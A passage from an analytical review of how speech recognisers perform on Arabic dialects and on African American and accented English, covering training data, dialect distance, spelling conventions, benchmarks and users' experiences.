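| Lebanese (MASC) | 30.0 | 28.1 | −2.0 |
| Jordanian (MASC) | 19.7 | 21.1 | +1.4 |
| Iraqi (MASC) | 31.1 | 34.6 | +3.5 |

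Pretraining on dialects did not harm MSA recognition and improved results on Egyptian and Saudi speech. Djanibekov and colleagues attribute the tiny Moroccan gain to the data, which contained far more Egyptian than Moroccan speech. That is plausible, but the mixture also contained more speech in total, so the effects of quantity and variety can't be separated. It also included recordings from SADA and the MGB contests, so pretraining had already exposed the recogniser to the sound of those programmes. Some of the smaller changes are probably noise. On a second Moroccan test, from MASC, the error rate rose from 47.6% to 49.4%, but the published rates are all multiples of 1/166, so the test seems to have 166 words and the rise amounts to three more errors.

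Fine-tuning on transcribed dialect speech had a much larger effect than dialect pretraining, which had lowered the Algerian WER by only 2.4 points. The fine-tuning data included no Algerian, Sudanese or Yemeni recordings. ArTST had a WER of 70.8% on Algerian and 69.3% on Sudanese after fine-tuning on the Al Jazeera broadcasts, compared with 45.2% and 40.7% after fine-tuning on 1,501 hours of MSA and eleven other dialects. Speech from one dialect can therefore help with another. However, these test recordings come from MASC, which also supplied most of the 1,501 hours, so part of the gain may come from learning how MASC's captions are worded.

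Compared with a separate model for each dialect, a single model trained on the pooled dialects had a lower error rate on Palestinian (46.2% against 53.5%) but a higher one on Egyptian (45.2% against 36.4%), for which there was plenty of data. Adding English, French and Spanish speech lowered error rates by 4 to 7 points on recordings that mix Arabic with English or French, but raised them by 4 to 16 points on several dialects.

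Djanibekov and colleagues also tried telling the model which dialect to expect. This made Egyptian much worse (61.1%), while letting the model guess the dialect gave the best average of all, probably because the labels are poor. When the researchers checked the "Syrian" test recordings in MASC by hand, they found that all of them were in MSA. Country labels are also coarse. Toyin points out in *How dialectal pretraining improves Arabic automatic speech recognition* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, MBZUAI, that dialects in the United Arab Emirates vary from one emirate to the next. Talafha and colleagues list words that differ between Cairo and Upper Egypt.

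A result from October 2026 supports the same conclusion. Arab News' *Saudi dataset cuts AI errors in Arabic dialects* (2026) reports that Nvidia further trained its Nemotron 3.5 recogniser on 133.7 hours of Najdi and Hijazi speech from SADA. After four and a half hours of training on two processors, the WER on Saudi dialects fell from about 55% to about 30%. Over the whole of SADA, the WER fell from 58.8% to 35.6% and the CER from 31.6% to 12.2%. The CER fell by a larger proportion, so many of the words it still got wrong were probably nearly right.

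These are Nvidia's own figures, which reached the newspaper through the Saudi state news agency. The training and test speech seem to come from the same collection. Khaled and colleagues measured the public version of Nemotron at 34.4% on their own Saudi recordings, presumably without the extra training. That leaves much less room for a 25-point gain on speech like theirs.

Sada-ASR's results suggest that a dialect's share of the training data does not by itself determine its error rate. Of the training audio for the nine varieties in the company's test, nearly half is in MSA, some 20% is Egyptian and roughly one-sixth is Saudi. Omani, Qatari and Lebanese each make up less than 2%, yet the error rate is 16% for Omani and Qatari and 25% for Lebanese. Saudi speech has at least eight times as much training audio as Omani, but its error rate is only 1.3 points lower.

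This is probably because Omani and Qatari benefit from the Saudi recordings and those of other Gulf dialects, as Algerian benefited from its neighbours in the ArTST experiment. Lebanese has no close relative among the varieties with large shares. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Lebanese was also the hardest variety for the other eleven systems in the test, which had different training data. The Lebanese recordings or transcripts may themselves be difficult.

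English has a similar shortage of dialect data. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2025 estimate that AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open text collections used to train language models, and that common quality filters remove it more often than mainstream English. In one study, further training on Black speech narrowed the racial gap but did not close it. Mojarad and Tang doubt that data is the whole explanation. Their best example is from Irish, where researchers balanced their training data across dialects and still got unequal error rates.

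### Distance from the standard

If recognisers learn mostly from standard speech, varieties further from the standard should be harder for them to transcribe. For AAE, linguists measure this distance as dialect density, the number of dialect features per word, and error rates rise with it. The closest Arabic equivalent is the Arabic Level of Dialectness (ALDi), which Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy (2023) define as the extent to which a sentence diverges from the standard language.

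The score comes from people's judgements. An earlier project had collected sentences from the websites of Egyptian, Jordanian and Saudi newspapers, mostly readers' comments, and asked three people to rate each one. Keleg and colleagues turned the ratings into numbers (0 for MSA, 1/3 for a little dialect, 2/3 for a mixture and 1 for mostly dialect) and took the mean:

ALDi = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃) / 3

The researchers scored 127,835 sentences by averaging the ratings for each one, so ratings of 1/3, 1/3 and 1 give a score of 0.56. They then trained a language model on 80% of the sentences to predict the score for new text. Raters agreed only moderately, at 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

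Unlike dialect density, ALDi does not count every feature equally. An Egyptian can say "the man cheered us" with a dialect verb that shares its root with the MSA verb, or with one that has no relative in MSA. Both sentences contain two dialect words, but readers perceive the second as more dialectal. However, ALDi misses pronunciation because it works only on text, whereas linguists code dialect density from recordings and include pronunciation. Arabic writing usually omits short vowels, so a sentence can look the same in MSA and in dialect but sound quite different.

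Sullivan and colleagues applied ALDi to the transcripts in Arab Voices and consider the lack of an audio version a major gap. In the MGB-2 broadcasts, 24.5% of utterances scored above 0.11 (at least a little dialect) and 1% above 0.77 (mostly dialect), while the telephone conversations were largely dialectal. Broadcasts have lower error rates than telephone calls, as the distance explanation predicts, but their better sound quality could also explain this. Sullivan and colleagues used the scores to describe the datasets and did not test whether the scores predict WER, so their work has no counterpart to the result for AAE.

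The transcripts and the recognisers' output both exist, so someone could run that test, but it would have to account for spelling. A dialect spelling raises a transcript's ALDi score and also makes a mismatch with the recogniser's output more likely. For example, the Egyptian and MSA spellings of "man" differ by one letter. If a transcriber chooses the Egyptian form and the recogniser writes the MSA form, the ALDi score and WER both rise, even if the recogniser identified the word correctly. Scoring against several transcripts would reduce the problem.

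Better evidence on distance comes from comparisons across dialects and languages. Kantharuban and colleagues found that recognisers lost less accuracy on dialects whose vocabulary was closer to the standard. Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, studied people who speak English as a second language. They scored how far each person's first language is from English, from 0 for identical to 100 for unrelated, and tested four recognisers on six collections of accented English. To allow for differences between the collections, they used the model

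log(expected WER) = β₀ + β₁ × distance + effect of the collection

For the small version of Whisper, β₁ was 0.41, so each unit of distance multiplies the expected WER by e^0.41, or about 1.5. The unit must be rescaled, probably to the whole range from the nearest language to the furthest, because a 50% increase for every point on a 100-point scale would give impossible error rates. Within single collections, distance explained from 1% to 56% of the variation in performance.

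The researchers also measured, at each layer of the recognisers' encoders, how far the representation of a non-native speaker's utterance lay from the average for native speakers. In Whisper, this separation followed linguistic distance more closely from the early or middle layers onwards, and greater separation went with higher error rates. Whisper's encoder evidently does not remove the accent before the decoder produces text. Nvidia's Canary separated speakers by first language just as clearly, but the separation predicted its errors less well. A recogniser may therefore be able to keep information about an accent and still transcribe the speech well.

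In the Fair-Speech collection the relationship was reversed, with lower error rates for people whose first language was further from English. One reason may be that the non-native speakers were hard to distinguish from native speakers. All the participants live in the United States, and four listeners who tried to tell the two groups apart were right only 58.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Another probable reason is that a measure based on first languages treats AAE and Mainstream US English as the same. Black Americans who grew up speaking English therefore have a linguistic distance of zero, yet they had the highest error rates among native speakers in this collection.

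These results concern second-language accents, not native dialects. But Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study of Greek that is closer to the Arabic case, in which recognition got steadily worse with distance from the standard variety.

### Dialect written as the standard

A recogniser can identify a dialect word correctly but write its standard equivalent. Khaled and colleagues compared the Lebanese output of Sada-ASR and Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 with the reference transcripts word by word. The table shows the most frequent replacements, roughly romanised.

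| Meaning | Lebanese reference | Output | Sada-ASR (times) | Microsoft (times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a lot" | *ktir* | *kathir* | 265 | 0 |
| "this" | *hayda* | *hadha* | 126 | 28 |
| "we" | *nehna* | *nahnu* | 121 | 24 |
| "more" | *aktar* | *akthar* | 96 | 1 |
| "like" | *mitl* | *mithl* | 94 | 93 |
| "you" | *inti* | *int* | 70 | 69 |

All the forms in the output column are standard or close to it. The first and fourth rows belong to one word family, which added 0.88 points to Sada-ASR's WER relative to Microsoft's system. All such consonant spellings together added 1.18 points, and 0.74 points in Syrian, which shares many of these words. Readers would lose little meaning from any of these spellings. Sada-ASR also often dropped a letter from the beginning of Lebanese verbs, which does more damage because it turns "he becomes" into "I become".

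The two systems transcribe the same recordings differently, so the tendency to write the standard form is learned and not an unavoidable result of the audio. Khaled and colleagues plan to train on more word-for-word Levantine transcripts with consistent dialect spelling.

The same preference appears in human transcripts of AAE. Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, collected six transcripts of the same ten hours of CORAAL interviews. Linguists had made one for CORAAL. Professional transcribers made three, two from the company Rev (one with a request for African American speech) and one from its competitor Amberscript. Rev's recogniser and Whisper produced the other two. Five of the seven researchers work for Rev.

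They scored the human transcripts against one another, as they would a recogniser's output, and got WERs between 10% and 20%. The recognisers' error rates varied by up to 5 points depending on which human transcript served as the reference. The researchers then tried to assign the differences to three causes. Most of those they could assign came from how literally people transcribed, for example whether they kept "um" and repeated words. Grammar came second, as when one transcript keeps an AAE construction and another has the mainstream form. Contractions and short forms such as "gonna" accounted for very few.

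Rev's human and machine transcripts resembled one another more than they resembled the other transcripts. Rev trained its recogniser on its transcribers' work, and its style guide tells transcribers to "use English grammar conventions" while preserving what the speaker said. These instructions conflict when the speaker uses AAE. Heuser and colleagues suspect that Rev's transcribers and recogniser both favour standard English. They were puzzled that grammar made up about the same share of the differences among Rev's transcripts as of the differences between Rev's and CORAAL's. But Rev's transcripts differed less from one another overall, so an equal share means fewer grammatical differences among them, which fits the suspicion.

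In both languages, transcribers who tidy up speech can pass the habit on to a recogniser. Part of the rise in WER that Mojarad and Tang measured when AAE speakers leave out "is" or "are" may come from recognisers that put the verb back in. WER does not separate such changes of style from misrecognised speech, although speakers may object to both.

### The choice of benchmarks

Metzger and colleagues attribute uneven progress in English partly to benchmarks, since only 12 of 61 evaluations by developers used a dataset designed to include different accents. Arabic research has a similar imbalance. Djanibekov and colleagues cite a review estimating that 89% of papers on Arabic speech recognition from 2011 to 2021 covered MSA, while only a quarter covered any dialect. Four of the six test sets on Hugging Face's Arabic leaderboard still contain largely formal speech.

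Benchmarks affect which recognition errors developers notice and try to fix. The evidence is circumstantial in both languages, because no one has trained the same recogniser twice with different benchmarks as the target. Sada-ASR offers a partial check. During training, its developers chose between versions by testing them on 1,482 utterances, with at most 100 from each variety, so MSA had no more weight than Omani. The finished system still made four times as many errors on Lebanese as on MSA, which suggests that balanced testing is not enough when the training data is uneven.

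Labels can also make a benchmark look more varied than it is. Arab Voices includes the "Syrian" recordings from MASC that turned out to be MSA, and Syrian appears to be one of its easiest dialects.

### Whose speech the errors affect

The English comparisons have a reference group whose natural speech gets a low error rate, but Arabic has no such group. Keleg and colleagues write that Arabs can understand and read Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), but that speaking it spontaneously is not natural for most of them. All twelve systems that Khaled and colleagues tested did worse on every dialect than on MSA.

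In English, speech recognisers work worse for people from particular regions, ethnic groups or communities of second-language speakers. Much of the Arabic gap is between two ways the same person speaks, so recognisers can work badly for nearly any Arabic speaker.

Recognisers make more errors on some Arabic dialects than on others, and speakers can avoid many of these errors by switching to MSA if they learned it well at school. The errors probably affect people with less education more, but the Arabic datasets could hardly show this. Sullivan and colleagues found that these datasets often record gender and sometimes age, but rarely education, social background or whether a speaker comes from a city or the countryside. Researchers studying English have used such information to discover that an apparent gender gap was mostly due to differences in the make-up of the groups, but most of the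 Arabic recordings don't allow this kind of analysis.

### How much of the error is real

The ArTST experiments give a more recent estimate of how much the lack of an agreed spelling inflates Arabic error rates. On the MGB-3 and MGB-5 recordings, the version with dialect pretraining had an average WER of 33.2% on Egyptian and 48.9% on Moroccan, but a multi-reference WER of 25.3% and 28.0%. Multi-reference scoring removed about a quarter of the Egyptian errors and more than two-fifths of the Moroccan ones, and it narrowed the gap between the two dialects from 15.7 points to 2.7.

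The true share of spurious errors is somewhat lower, because the lenient score also accepts the transcribers' mistakes. But nearly all other dialect tests have a single transcript, so their error rates are inflated in the same way, by an unknown amount. Ghahroodi and colleagues saw signs of this in Almieyar, where many words counted as wrong shared most of their letters with the reference.

Transcripts of AAE also differ by 10% to 20%, about as much as transcripts of Egyptian YouTube videos, which differed by an average of 17% before normalisation. The causes and remedies are not the same, however. AAE transcribers mostly disagree about whether to write down an "um", a false start or a non-standard verb, and clear instructions could settle most of that. Transcribers of Moroccan Arabic may agree on what to write down and still spell the words differently.

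### Findings that do not fit

Several results do not follow the common pattern, in which a variety with less data and more distance from the standard has a higher error rate.

- Sada-ASR's largest lead over Microsoft's system, 4.3 points, is on Omani, which has less than 2% of its training audio.
- Whisper had a WER of 36.0% on the Kuwaiti recordings in MASC, while ArTST, after fine-tuning on Kuwaiti, had 46.2%. The test has only about 175 words, so the difference is some 17 words.
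- Egyptian has more training data than most dialects, yet it was the hardest dialect family in Almieyar for three leading systems, perhaps because that test has so few Egyptian speakers.
- Mojarad and Tang cite a 2024 study in which Whisper transcribed North American accents more accurately than British and Australian ones. Standard British English has as much prestige as any variety and has plenty of written text. What seems to matter is how far a variety is from the bulk of the training speech, which for English is American.
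- IBM's recogniser had the same error rate for Black and white speakers in the Pacific Northwest, although three competitors did not.

Only the fourth of these fits a pattern found in other studies, since SD-QA also found that a US model worked best for American speakers. The rest involve few speakers, few words or a single system, and may not hold in a larger test.

### What errors cost speakers

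In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) studied what people do when a speech recogniser fails them, which error rates do not show. Between 2023 and 2025, they put the same questions, in interviews or an online survey, to 215 regular users of voice technology in four American communities: Black speakers in Atlanta, Black and French Creole speakers on the Gulf Coast, Caribbean and Hispanic speakers in Miami Beach, and Native Americans in Tucson.

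| Response | Share of participants (%) |
|---|---|
| Repeat what they said | 82.8 |
| Speak louder | 72.9 |
| Slow down | 71.3 |
| Pronounce words more carefully | 66.7 |
| Feel excluded because of culture, ethnicity or race | 53.5 |
| Stop using the technology | 49.8 |
| Feel self-conscious about their speech | 27.4 |

The figures for speaking louder, slowing down and pronouncing carefully exclude Atlanta, where the questionnaire offered a single broader option instead. In Tucson, 20 of the 25 participants said they stop using the technology when it fails, though some may have meant giving up on one request rather than for good.

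In the interviews, people often blamed themselves while knowing the fault lay elsewhere. One participant in Tucson always wondered what they were doing wrong, but added that it is "really not your fault". One from the Gulf Coast described putting on a "white voice" to get a quick answer from Siri. An Atlanta participant wrote, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." In 2021, Mengesha and colleagues had reported similar feelings among Black users, who also changed how they spoke to be understood.

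Despite this, 81% expected recognisers to understand them at least three-quarters of the time, and 75.5% were willing to give voice recordings to improve the systems, though some wanted payment. Liang and Wassink argue that developers should pay the communities and share decisions with them, since speakers already do extra work every time they repeat or rephrase a request.

The survey has no comparison group of Mainstream US English speakers, who also repeat themselves to their phones, so it cannot show how much of the repetition is due to dialect. The researchers recruited through community centres, universities, a conference of Black engineers and word of mouth, so the percentages do not represent the four communities as a whole. The accounts of self-blame are stronger evidence than the percentages because they describe something that error rates cannot measure.

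Comparable evidence for Arabic is hard to find. The earlier user studies that Liang and Wassink review concern English, including Australian Aboriginal English, and the research on Casablanca, Arab Voices, Almieyar and Sada-ASR measured transcripts without asking speakers about the effects. Other researchers may well have surveyed Arabic users. If the American results carry over, Arabic speakers who switch to MSA for a machine could be making a considerable effort, because Liang and Wassink cite research suggesting that people in diglossic communities expend mental effort when they suppress the variety that does not suit the occasion. Khaled and colleagues also mention that callers to a customer-service line cannot see the transcript and so cannot correct it.
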